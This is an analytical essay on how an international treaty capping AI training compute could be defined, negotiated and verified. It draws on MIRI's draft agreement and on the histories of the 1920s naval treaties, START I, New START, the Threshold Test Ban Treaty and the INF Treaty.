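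The memory cap can also be unfair. On a job that needs only one byte for every 1,000 operations, both chips run at full speed, so under the arithmetic cap alone, 1,000 of chip A and 2,500 of chip B would do the same amount of work. If the memory cap is added, the country with chip B has to get rid of 1,500 chips and is left with 40% of its rival's output on this job. Whether the memory cap makes the treaty fairer depends on which job the two countries care about, and they would probably not agree on that.

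MIRI's draft had a mild version of this problem. It defined a cluster by operations per second alone, and Scher and colleagues wrote that memory and other features of chips "matter less". But 107 H20s fit under a limit of 16 H100s when measured by TPP, and together they have eight times the memory bandwidth of the 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), published five months after the draft, added a second test. A group of chips now also counts as a cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This reduces the largest group of H20s that can go undeclared from 107 to 13, and the largest group of H200s from 16 to nine.

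MIRI added the memory limit because it worried about training spread over many small sites, and it estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of doing this secretly. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 conference paper, also recommends that governments set thresholds for both memory and compute. Together, these are reasonable evidence that one parameter was too few for deciding which clusters to inspect. Memory capacity is also an imperfect stand-in for memory bandwidth, because a chip with a small amount of very fast memory could perform well within the limit, although chip makers usually increase capacity and bandwidth together.

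### What no hardware cap closes

The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP avoids the problem of chips A and B because it counts the operations a developer carries out, whatever the rated speed of the chips, so the same run has the same total on H20s as on H100s. But a developer can still train a better model with the same number of operations, or use operations that the ban doesn't count.

#### Better algorithms

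Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, more than DeepSeek-R1 used. A run at the limit would match the largest runs of 2025 in less than six years. MIRI says newer data suggest a faster trend, and if the computation needed fell by a factor of ten each year, this would take less than three years.

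Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven. A treaty would have more trouble handling a jump like that than steady progress, because officials might get little warning.

The cluster-size threshold would also have to fall. If 16 H100s is the right threshold today and methods improve threefold each year, the right threshold would be about five H100s after one year and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if possible.

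The draft treaty would also restrict research. It would ban work on more capable general AI, and monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that if a treaty limits only computation, AI will keep improving through better methods. This follows from their own figures. It also means the 10²⁴ limit won't work without research restrictions, which nobody can state as a number. A government can count its rival's chips, but to verify the research restrictions it would have to judge what a few thousand of the rival's researchers were thinking about.

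#### Distillation

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less computation than the teacher's training took. The MIRI draft would let people keep using models from before the agreement, including those trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so many potential teachers would remain available.

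A single limit on compute doesn't settle how to count distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". If a treaty adds the teacher's training to the student's total, any small model that learned from a big one would exceed the limit. That might include many models, since so much online text now comes from AI. If the treaty leaves the teacher's training out, the total would be a poor measure of what the student can do. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators count all computation that contributes directly to a model's parameters unless a rule excludes it. They give guidelines for distillation and a few other techniques, but warn that each new definition gives developers a reason to design around it.

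Distillation would do more to help a state or company catch up with the best existing models than to help anyone surpass them, because a student model doesn't usually end up much better than its teacher. It is therefore a smaller gap than better algorithms in an agreement that aims to stop superintelligence, though it would matter more in one that aimed to preserve a lead.

#### Compute spent when a model runs

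Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to answer a question in 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of working, it uses about 100 times as many operations and will often give a better answer. Its training compute is the same in both cases, and a ban on training runs does not cover the operations used to answer questions.

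A developer can have a model attempt thousands of problems, keep the best attempts and train on them. Erben and colleagues think this has weakened the link between the size of the main training run and what a model can do. It also makes training harder to distinguish from use, because most of the computation goes into running the model.

A cap on the chips a country owns would limit its total computing power for all uses, since a chip that is answering questions isn't available for training. It wouldn't control how the country divides that total. A country with a million H100s could use them to serve hundreds of millions of users or put most of them to work on a single research problem.

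The MIRI draft does not restrict the use of existing models, partly so that people keep the benefits and partly because controls on use would be more intrusive. According to the draft, this works only while no existing model is dangerous to run. Once developers have trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, the agreement would have to limit running models too.

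#### Counting the operations

Erben and colleagues also point out that there is no standard way to count training computation. One method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time, and the result depends on how busy the chips were. A thousand H100s running for 12 days do about 10²⁴ operations if they average half their rated speed, but only 7 × 10²³ if they average 35%. The other method multiplies the model's operations per token by the number of training tokens. It works well for simple designs and less well for models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

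The study suggests asking developers for both figures, so that a large difference would prompt questions. A treaty would also have to specify which figure counts when a run comes out at 1.2 × 10²⁴ by one method and 9 × 10²³ by the other.

### A limit low enough to stand alone

Supporters of a single cap can answer many of these points by proposing a very low one. If the limit is far below anything dangerous, it doesn't matter much that some developers get two or three times as much out of the same compute as others.

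In the two-chip example, the negotiators could cut the arithmetic cap from one million trillion operations a second to 400,000 trillion instead of adding a memory cap. A country could then own 1,000 of chip B and deliver 400,000 trillion operations a second on the demanding job, the same maximum as with two caps. But a country with chip A could own only 400 chips and would deliver 160,000 trillion, so the simpler rule would put it at a disadvantage until it replaced its chips.

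MIRI makes a similar argument about training. Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to build superintelligence, so MIRI compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is, and who should therefore brake hard. It proposes a large margin. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could own without declaring them, would need about 1,000 years to match the largest training run of 2025. Better memory or a faster connection would do little to shorten that time.

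The European study uses the same unit but makes the opposite recommendation. Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Crossing the European threshold brings extra duties, such as testing and reporting, and the EU can also impose those duties on a model below it, so the threshold can miss some models without much harm. The MIRI threshold decides what nobody may build, and a model just below it might not be reviewed again for months, so its drafters have better reasons to leave a wide margin.

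A lower cap lasts a few years longer, but improvements in algorithms use up the margin at the same rate wherever it starts, so the cap then needs the research ban or another cut. A low cap also makes cheating harder to detect. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000, and it concedes that governments probably can't reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s. MIRI also had to add a memory limit to its definition of a cluster, even though the threshold was already very low. The reply therefore works better for the ban itself, which is still a single number, than for the rules inspectors would use to enforce it.

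A threshold set too low would also throw away a great deal of value. MIRI accepts this, and accepts that its own threshold is lower than the compute used to train models it doesn't consider dangerous. For the leading companies, a limit of 10²⁴ would amount to a ban on new general models, which brings it close to the limits of zero that Schelling thought rivals could keep. But the draft lets the coalition make exceptions for activities such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medicine, and some of those could go above the limit. Somebody would then have to define a medical model, and a developer who couldn't get permission for a general model would have a strong incentive to add some medical training so that it met the definition.

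## Whether more parameters make agreement harder to reach

People disagree about whether extra parameters make it harder for two rivals to agree on a compute cap. Some think each parameter adds a number to negotiate and another way for the terms to favour one side, while others think a longer list gives negotiators more to trade. Which view fits a given negotiation depends a lot on whether the two sides have the same strengths.

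### Deals that need two issues

Suppose state A has chips with fast arithmetic and state B has chips with fast memory. Each wants to limit what the other's chips do well. The table gives invented scores for how much better or worse off each state would be than with no agreement.

| Terms | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on arithmetic | −2 | +5 |
| Cap on memory bandwidth | +5 | −2 |
| Both caps | +3 | +3 |
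| Both caps and a mild interconnect cap | +6 | +1 |
| Both caps and a strict interconnect cap | +9 | −1 |

A would refuse the arithmetic cap alone and B would refuse the memory cap alone, but both would sign an agreement that combined them. If A then insists on a mild interconnect cap, B is still slightly better off than with no agreement and may sign, although A takes most of the gain. With a strict interconnect cap, the two states' combined gain is larger still, but B is worse off than with no agreement and refuses to sign.

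Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economics of exchange to argue for this kind of bundling. They also noticed that most of the famous linkage proposals of their day were instead motivated by governments' desire to use a strong position on one issue as leverage on others. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, explained that adding an issue can create a range of deals that both sides would accept, but it can also shrink or destroy that range, or let the stronger side take more.

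*Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that both papers warn that bundling makes negotiating harder. It asks whether states would choose to bundle at all. Bundling may bring more states into an agreement they would otherwise leave to others, but it may also drive some away from an agreement they would have joined by itself. The paper also cites a 2001 paper by Alberto Alesina and colleagues, which found a trade-off between the number of subjects an agreement covers and the number of states that join it.

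The scores in the table assume that each cap has the same value whatever else is in the deal. For compute, this assumption probably understates the benefit of bundling, because a cap on arithmetic is worth more when a memory cap stops the other side from compensating with more memory.

Schelling made both arguments within a page of each other in his 1960 essay. He called it "probably a mathematically sound principle" that biases cancel out as a package grows. Suppose each measure gives the two sides a joint gain of 1 and tilts the deal by 1 towards a randomly chosen side. Four measures then give a gain of 4 with a typical tilt of 2, and sixteen give a gain of 16 with a typical tilt of only 4. But if a strong negotiator picks the measures, the tilts aren't random, and sixteen measures could tilt the deal by 16.

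But Schelling warned that finely drawn bans are hard to negotiate and soon go out of date. Between two rounds of the test-ban talks, somebody worked out that a country could muffle an underground explosion ("decoupling"), which made a ban look harder to police than it had a year earlier. Schelling thought negotiators should expect such surprises every time. He also noted that Americans argued more about a ban on small tests than about a ban on all tests, because the narrower measure looked more one-sided. So he seems to have favoured packages of broad measures rather than long lists of technical thresholds.

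### Cruisers

The same question arose at the naval conferences of the 1920s. In Washington, between November 1921 and February 1922, five powers agreed on a ratio for battleships and aircraft carriers of 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan, and about 1.7 each for France and Italy. The American navy's General Board, a committee of senior officers, had wanted a million tons of battleships. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes instead proposed that everyone stop building, which would have left the United States with roughly half that tonnage.

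Agreement on even this simple ratio depended partly on other issues. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, explains that Japan accepted it only after the United States promised not to build new naval bases or fortifications in the western Pacific. A separate pact replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which had worried Washington. All three big naval powers also wanted to save money, according to Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*.

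The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit how many cruisers a navy could have. TIME reported in 1927 that the result was a new type of super-cruiser. By then the British Empire was building 13 of them, and Japan was building or planning eight.

That summer the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Americans proposed keeping the 5:5:3 ratio and counting all cruisers together, with up to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain. They had few overseas bases, so they wanted large ships with a long range. Britain had worldwide shipping routes to patrol, so it wanted 70 to 75 cruisers, most of them small and totaling about 600,000 tons, and a strict limit on heavy cruisers.

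No single tonnage figure could suit both the British and the Americans. At 300,000 tons, 75 British cruisers would have averaged 4,000 tons each, while the Americans could have built 30 of the largest cruisers. At 600,000 tons, the Americans could have built 60. The Americans raised their figure to 400,000 tons, but the conference broke up after six and a half weeks.

Bad preparation caused some of the failure. Admiral Hilary Jones, an American delegate, had visited London twice beforehand and heard that Britain accepted parity, but nobody told him how many cruisers it wanted. At one point the American ambassador threatened to leave because a British delegate was so rude to Jones. According to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, a book chapter on the aftermath, the governments blamed their experts and decided that technical specialists couldn't reach agreement and should only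 advise.

The conference also reopened the simple part of the earlier deal. Britain revealed that it had measured its battleships in a different kind of ton and that they came to 604,000 standard tons. According to Braisted, this put the real ratio nearer to 6:5:3.

#### The yardstick

In 1929 the Americans tried to find an exchange rate between different types of cruiser, which they called a yardstick. Jones suggested that if an 8-inch gun was worth 1, a 6-inch gun was worth 0.96, because it fired faster and was just as effective at normal range. Even within one navy, there was disagreement about age. Jones thought a cruiser kept 60% of its value at the end of its twenty-year life, while the General Board said 50%. At that age, a 5,000-ton ship with 6-inch guns would count as 2,880 tons by his figure and 2,400 by the Board's. Over twenty such ships, the difference is 9,600 tons, or nearly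 one heavy cruiser. TIME reported that when the Americans offered to explain the formula privately at a League of Nations meeting, neither Britain nor Japan asked to see it.

The London conference of 1930 split cruisers into two categories by gun size and gave each navy more of the kind it wanted.

| Tons allowed | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 |
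| Total | 323,500 | 339,000 |

The cruiser agreement resembles the two-issue deal in the invented example. Negotiators had failed to agree on a single limit for all cruisers, but they reached a deal once there were two. The extra limit wasn't the only reason, since a new British government had cut its demand to 50 cruisers and the Depression had made all sides keener to save money.

The treaty did contain one exchange rate. The United States could exchange each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light cruisers. If it exchanged all three, its cruiser total would be 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's. The negotiators had evidently chosen the rate to make the totals match. At that rate, a ton of light cruiser was worth about 0.66 of a ton of heavy cruiser, compared with Jones's figure of 0.96 for the guns alone.

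France and Italy stayed out of these limits, mainly because Italy wanted parity with France and France refused. Since 1926, France had argued for a simpler rule, a single total that each navy could use for whatever ships it liked, which would have suited France's reliance on submarines. Alesina's trade-off would predict a smaller coalition for the longer list of limits, but the quarrel over status explains it at least as well.

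### What took START I nine years

Much of the delay in negotiating START I, the usual evidence that detail slows negotiations, came from disputes over weapons the treaty didn't cover. The talks opened in mid-1982 and the two sides signed in July 1991. The Soviet Union walked out in late 1983 because the United States had begun to deploy shorter-range missiles in Europe, and the talks resumed only in March 1985. Until September 1989, the Soviet Union also refused to conclude any START cuts without limits on Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences in space.

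By late 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had settled on ceilings of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, nearly five years before they signed START. A treaty with only those two limits would probably not have come any sooner, because Mikhail Gorbachev was still holding out for limits on missile defence, and American officials would not have signed without limits on heavy missiles. Gorbachev's demand was an attempt at linkage, and it failed because Reagan wasn't willing to trade missile defence for anything Gorbachev offered.

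The sublimits and counting rules took up much of the remaining time. *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the START talks, traces how the two sides changed their positions on each.

| Issue | American position | Soviet position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy missiles | Deep cuts | No special cuts | Halved to 154 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,500, later 4,800 | Freedom to mix | 4,900 |
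| Warheads counted per American bomber with cruise missiles | 6, later 10 | 20 or more | 10, for up to 150 bombers |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limit | Ban above 600 km range | Separate declarations |
| Mobile missiles | Ban | Allow | Allowed, with up to 1,100 warheads |

The biases did not cancel out. *Negotiating Primacy* scores five disputes, including missile defence, and finds that the United States won three and came out ahead in a fourth, while the Soviet Union won only on mobile missiles. A Soviet general complained that the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles". The complaint had some merit, since Admiral William Crowe, the top American military officer, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

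Gorbachev signed anyway, because he thought small nuclear advantages meant little when each side could destroy the other. He also needed to cut military spending and hoped for Western aid, and in 1991 he hurried to settle the last issues in time for the G7 summit. If that account is right, most of what he wanted in return was outside the treaty.

In September 1989, the Soviet Union stopped linking START to missile defence and agreed to take sea-launched missiles out of the limits. The negotiators needed another 22 months to finish the treaty, and spent them largely on bombers, mobile missiles and inspections. Those 22 months are the best available guess at how much time START's detail added. The guess is rough because the negotiators had done some of this work before 1989, and because the Gulf War delayed a summit planned for early 1991.

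### Six months and one year

The Moscow Treaty was signed about six months after George W. Bush announced his cuts, and the main argument seems to have been over whether to have a written agreement at all. The Arms Control Association reports that Bush doubted the need for a binding text and that his government agreed to one in February.

Donald Rumsfeld thought the Moscow Treaty was quick to negotiate because it ignored the differences between the United States and Russia. Rumsfeld (2002), *Testimony for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee regarding the Moscow Treaty*, lists what a traditional negotiation would have had to balance: Russia could still produce warheads and the United States couldn't, the American economy was far larger, and Russia could deter nearby hostile states with short-range weapons, while the distant United States needed more intercontinental ones. He dreaded a "mind-numbing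 debate" over how many short-range weapons should equal one intercontinental weapon. But he also said the United States would have made its cuts whatever Russia did. A treaty is easy to finish when neither side needs anything from the other, and that would not be true of a compute cap between rivals racing to get ahead.

Rumsfeld told the senators that with the old approach the two countries would still be negotiating. New START, which has several hundred pages of detail, took a year to negotiate. Talks began in April 2009, and the presidents still hoped to sign that December, according to the Arms Control Association's *START Follow-On Treaty* (2009). START I expired on 5 December without a replacement, and the presidents signed New START four months later. Telemetry and missile defence took up much of the last part of the talks, so a good part of the delay wasn't about the three ceilings.

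That speed came partly from experience with START I. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) put the intensive phase in Geneva at only a few months. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American delegation, told the journal *Security Index* in 2011 that many of the experts on both sides had been START I inspectors and had visited each other's bases repeatedly, so they knew the procedures they were reusing. New START is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree quickly on detailed rules they have already used, but weak evidence about how quickly they could write such rules from scratch.

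Negotiators of a compute cap would have little earlier work to build on. The closest thing is the set of definitions in US export controls, such as total processing performance (TPP). American officials wrote those alone, to keep chips from China, so Chinese negotiators may not want to start from them.

### An exchange rate for every parameter

Comparing different chips raises the cruiser problem again, because their relative worth depends on the parameter used. By TPP, one H100 equals 6.7 H20s. By memory bandwidth it equals only 0.84 of an H20, and by interconnect bandwidth the two chips are equal. A cap set at the level of 1,000 H100s would allow a country 6,689 H20s if measured by TPP, but only 837 if measured by memory bandwidth. A country with H20s would therefore argue for TPP, and a rival with H100s would argue for memory bandwidth.

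Putting both caps in the treaty doesn't settle the argument, because the added parameter makes the deal more lopsided. The country with H20s would have to stop at 837 of them, which would leave it with an eighth of its rival's arithmetic capacity.

Negotiators could set unequal limits, as the London Naval Treaty did. For example, the country with H100s might be allowed 1,000 of them and the country with H20s 3,000. The second country would then have 45% of the first's arithmetic throughput and 3.6 times its memory bandwidth. The two countries wouldn't have to agree on whether that's fair, because each would only have to prefer the deal to no agreement. A single index would be harder to negotiate because they would have to agree on its weights, as the yardstick's designers found when they had to weight ships' guns and age.

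This works only if the two countries are strong in different things. If one has better chips on every measure, adding parameters gives the other nothing to trade, and compensation has to come from elsewhere, as Gorbachev hoped it would. For a compute cap, that could mean export licences or easier trade terms.

Adding countries would increase the number of ratios to settle. Five countries dividing a single total must settle four ratios, as the five navies did for battleships at Washington. With three parameters and unlike chips, they must settle twelve.

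## Whether more parameters bring more compliance disputes

The American and Russian record only partly supports the argument, often made by people who prefer short agreements, that every added parameter gives the parties something else to dispute. The argument is narrowly true, since a treaty that never mentions missile canisters can't produce a dispute about measuring them. START I had seven numerical limits and produced many disputes, most of them minor. But two treaties that each had a single simple limit produced long and serious disputes.

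Compliance disputes differ in kind as well as number. In a dispute over definition, the parties agree on the facts but disagree about what a treaty term covers. In a dispute over measurement, they agree on what the treaty limits but get different figures for it. A dispute over access concerns what inspectors may see or record. In a dispute over deliberate breach, one party knows it has broken the rule and denies it. These kinds are hard to tell apart in practice, because a government accused of deliberate breach will usually say the dispute is about definition or measurement.

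### START I

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) gives an unusually full public list of American complaints under START I because Congress had asked officials to identify every open question.

| American complaint about Russia | Kind | Position in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers on reentry vehicles were too large for inspectors to count what was underneath | Access | Partly settled |
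| Inspectors could not measure some missile canisters | Access | Partly settled |
| Russia did not hand over all the telemetry from some test flights | Access | Open |
| New mobile launchers went to an undeclared "break-in" site before Russia reported them | Definition | Open |
| Russia based some mobile launchers outside their declared areas | Open breach | Closed |

The dispute over covers shows that a small point could occupy the two sides for years. START I let the inspected side cover its reentry vehicles to hide their shape, as long as inspectors could still count them. Some Russian covers were so big that inspectors couldn't rule out extra vehicles. Russia also put other covered objects on the missiles and said that they weren't reentry vehicles. It let the Americans check these objects with radiation detectors, which helped, but START I counted a reentry vehicle whether or not it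 was nuclear, so an object with a negative reading could still be one. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, inspectors took extra measurements of the covers on one type of missile after a demonstration at a Russian base in February 2006.

The dispute over new launchers was about when a launcher had left its factory, which is when START I began to count it. Russia drove some new launchers to a site more than 60 miles away without declaring that they had left.

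These complaints came from the inspections and data exchanges, which a treaty with only the two main ceilings would also have needed. None was about a sublimit. In December 2001, Russia and the other former Soviet states in the treaty declared 4,894 warheads on ballistic missiles, six below the sublimit of 4,900, and the State Department accepted that they had complied. Under START I's counting rules, anyone who knew how many missiles there were could work out the total.

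When START I expired in 2009, some disputes were still open. Collina and Crail (2010), in *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*, report that the State Department found Russia had kept to the central limits for all fifteen years. Rose Gottemoeller, then the official responsible for compliance, said that the two sides had settled the most significant disputes, including those over reentry vehicles and mobile launchers, and that the remaining issues were minor technical ones that "went away" with the treaty. Gottemoeller, who was trying to get New START through the Senate, also said that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START I. That was too generous, since the 2005 report had used the word "violate" about the new launchers.

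Russia also objected that the United States had turned five missile silos in California into launchers for missile defence interceptors, and that Moscow couldn't be sure converted B-1 bombers would stay conventional. The Hindu reports a further Russian complaint, that Washington had withheld telemetry from some Trident II launches on the grounds that the missiles were British. New START's negotiators removed the silo dispute by adding a rule against any more conversions of that kind.

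Even minor disputes caused political problems. During the debate on New START, Senator John McCain called Russia's compliance record "a matter of significant concern," citing the unresolved START issues and doubts about Russian chemical and biological weapons.

### New START

New START had fewer limits than START I and looser rules for removing weapons from the count. The most persistent Russian complaint came from those looser rules.

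To meet New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers, the United States disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), a website run by the analyst Pavel Podvig, reports that the navy apparently removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the tube covers shut. Russia objected that the navy could reverse the tube conversions. The United States replied that the treaty didn't require conversions to be permanent and that Russian inspectors could check the tubes while the treaty lasted.

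The treaty required a converted launcher to be "incapable" of launching missiles and required that the other side be able to confirm this. If the other side had doubts, the owner had to give a demonstration, but the treaty did not say that the demonstration had to convince anyone. Podvig first thought that Russia had a good case, but he decided it was weaker after finding that the protocol let a country choose any one of several procedures, including removing the gas generators. He also understood that the procedures were loose partly because Russia had complained about the cost of scrapping weapons under START I.

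The remaining complaint was about four US training silos. START had counted them as training launchers. New START counted only "full-scale" ones, and the Americans argued that a silo that couldn't fire a missile wasn't full-scale. Russia said in 2021 that the United States was 101 over the limit, counting the tubes, bombers and silos together, according to The New Daily (2021).

The two governments never settled this dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) notes that in 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the submarine tubes once the treaty expired. So Russia was right that the conversions were reversible, although that doesn't make them a breach.

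The main American complaint was about access. The two sides had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites, using a clause that allows temporary exemptions. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a survey in an American law journal, Russia said that travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, which the State Department denied. The department also said the clause was meant for particular sites with particular problems. In January 2023 it found Russia in breach for refusing inspections and for failing to reschedule a meeting of the treaty's commission within 45 days. Russia suspended its participation the next month.

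The United States was no longer sure that Russia was within New START's limit on deployed warheads, one of the treaty's three ceilings. In September 2022 Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The department added that inspections and data exchanges would have reduced the uncertainty but not eliminated it.

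### One number: the Threshold Test Ban

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. Its one limit is that neither side may test a nuclear weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The two sides argued about Soviet compliance for much of the next sixteen years.

Neither side could measure the other's explosions directly, so they estimated yields from seismic waves. An underground explosion sends out waves that instruments record thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists work out a magnitude, m, from the size of the waves, and then use a formula based on explosions of known yield. For the American test site in Nevada, a widely used version, with the yield Y in kilotons, is

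m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

A 150-kiloton test in Nevada therefore has a magnitude of about 5.7. But the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that lets them through with little loss. A suitable formula there is closer to

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

This gives a 150-kiloton test a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst using the Nevada formula would estimate the yield of that Soviet test at about 460 kilotons, three times the limit. American officials knew about this bias and corrected for some of it, but specialists disagreed for years about how large the correction should be.

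The estimates also had random errors, which officials put at about a factor of two. If that range covers 95% of the errors, and the Soviet Union had carried out 20 tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about ten would have appeared to violate the limit even though all 20 complied, and two or three would have looked larger than 225 kilotons.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the evidence was ambiguous but that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Many seismologists disagreed. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

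The 1974 agreement required each side to give the other the yields of a few past tests at each site, so that both could correct their formulas. But they were to exchange these figures only when they ratified the treaty, and the United States put off ratification, partly because it doubted it could check the yields.

In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site, using a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. A new protocol, signed in 1990, gave each side the right to use this method on any test the other planned above 50 kilotons, to take rock samples at tests above 35 kilotons, and to record larger tests at seismic stations inside the other country. The protocol is many times longer than the treaty, which has five short articles. The protocol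 took effect in December 1990, two months after the last Soviet test, so American scientists never measured a Soviet test under it.

### One range: the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. This is a limit of zero, the type Schelling thought rivals could keep most easily, and for years it seemed to work. The two sides had destroyed about 2,600 missiles by 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and in 2005 the State Department had no complaints about Russian compliance. The Arms Control Association's *No Evidence of INF Treaty Violation in 2013 Compliance Report* (2013) notes that that year's report still contained none.

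In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. Outsiders can't determine that by looking at the missile, so they have to watch a long flight or estimate the fuel load.

The treaty also allowed each side to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had used this exception to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. He said it flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then flew it for shorter distances from a mobile one.

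Russia said that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister and launcher, but American officials said that a static display couldn't show how far the missile flew. They were right, though they published little of their own evidence. The United States left the INF Treaty in August. In 2025 Ukraine's government said that a 9M729 had flown more than 1,200 kilometres and hit a target there. If that is correct, the Russian figure is very hard to believe.

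Russia complained in turn that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The United States denied that those launchers were equipped to do so. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, it test-fired a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, attributes the end of the treaty to the Russian violation. That was probably the main reason, but the Trump administration also disliked that the treaty left China free to build such missiles.

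### What four treaties can show

| Treaty | Numerical limits | Main disputes | Kind | How they ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 7 | Covers, canisters, telemetry, mobile launchers | Mostly access | Mostly settled; the rest lapsed in 2009 |
| New START | 3 | Converted launchers; refused inspections | Definition and access | Unsettled at expiry in 2026 |
| Threshold Test Ban | 1 | Size of Soviet tests | Measurement | New measuring rules in 1990 |
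| INF | 1, a ban | Range of the 9M729 | Probably deliberate breach | US withdrawal in 2019 |

START I had the most limits of the four treaties and arguably the best record on disputes. Four treaties are far too few to show that more limits reduce disputes, though. START I was in force during the friendliest period in relations between the United States and Russia, while the dispute over New START's inspections came during the war in Ukraine. The Russian analyst Andrey Baklitskiy called the suspension of New START "a political decision" (quoted in Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). With relations that bad, Russia could probably have found a reason to suspend a treaty however many limits it had.

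The number of disputes is also a poor way to compare treaties, because inspections reveal problems that might otherwise go unnoticed. The Americans complained about the size of Russian covers because their inspectors saw them on site. The Moscow Treaty had no inspectors and no definitions, so the two sides had almost nothing to complain about, although they were counting different things. The public record is also selective, because governments write their own compliance reports and have reasons to exaggerate some disputes and play down others.

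Counting disputes is less useful than asking whether a dispute left either side unsure that the other was keeping to a limit. The State Department was willing to say that Russia had kept to all of START I's limits. The disputes over the Threshold Test Ban and the INF Treaty were each about the treaty's only limit.

New START is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because its three ceilings were in the same treaty and went through the same political crisis. After inspections stopped, the United States reported doubts about Russia's compliance with the warhead ceiling but not the other two. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, gives the likely reason. Satellites and other national means can count missiles, launchers and bombers fairly well, but not the warheads on them. Russia was also much closer to the warhead ceiling than to the others, with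 1,549 of 1,550 warheads but only 540 of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so a small error mattered more. Both factors probably contributed to the doubts.

These cases suggest that disputes depend more on how directly each side can observe an agreement's parameters than on how many there are. One parameter that a side has to infer, such as the yield of an explosion or the range of a missile, can cause more disputes than several that anyone can count.

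### Counting chips and estimating training

A limit on training FLOP resembles the limit on nuclear yield because outsiders have to infer the figure. An estimate from chips and running time depends on a guess about how busy the chips were, and that guess can bias the result, much as calibrating to the rock under Nevada biased estimates of Soviet yields.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors know that a developer ran 1,000 H100s for ten days on 8-bit numbers. If the chips averaged 35% of their rated speed, the run used about 6 × 10²³ operations and was legal. If the inspectors assume 60%, because their own country's engineers usually manage that, they will get just over 10²⁴ and report a breach. Both sides could be honest. Detailed logs from the developer could settle the matter, but the dispute would then be over the inspectors' access to those logs.

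Chip counts are easier to check, because an inspector inside a data centre can count the chips and read their serial numbers. A satellite can photograph the building but not the chips in it, just as it can photograph a missile silo but not the warheads on the missile. So if a government stopped inspections, its rival would soon be unsure how many chips it had. Hidden chips would be a problem under any limit.

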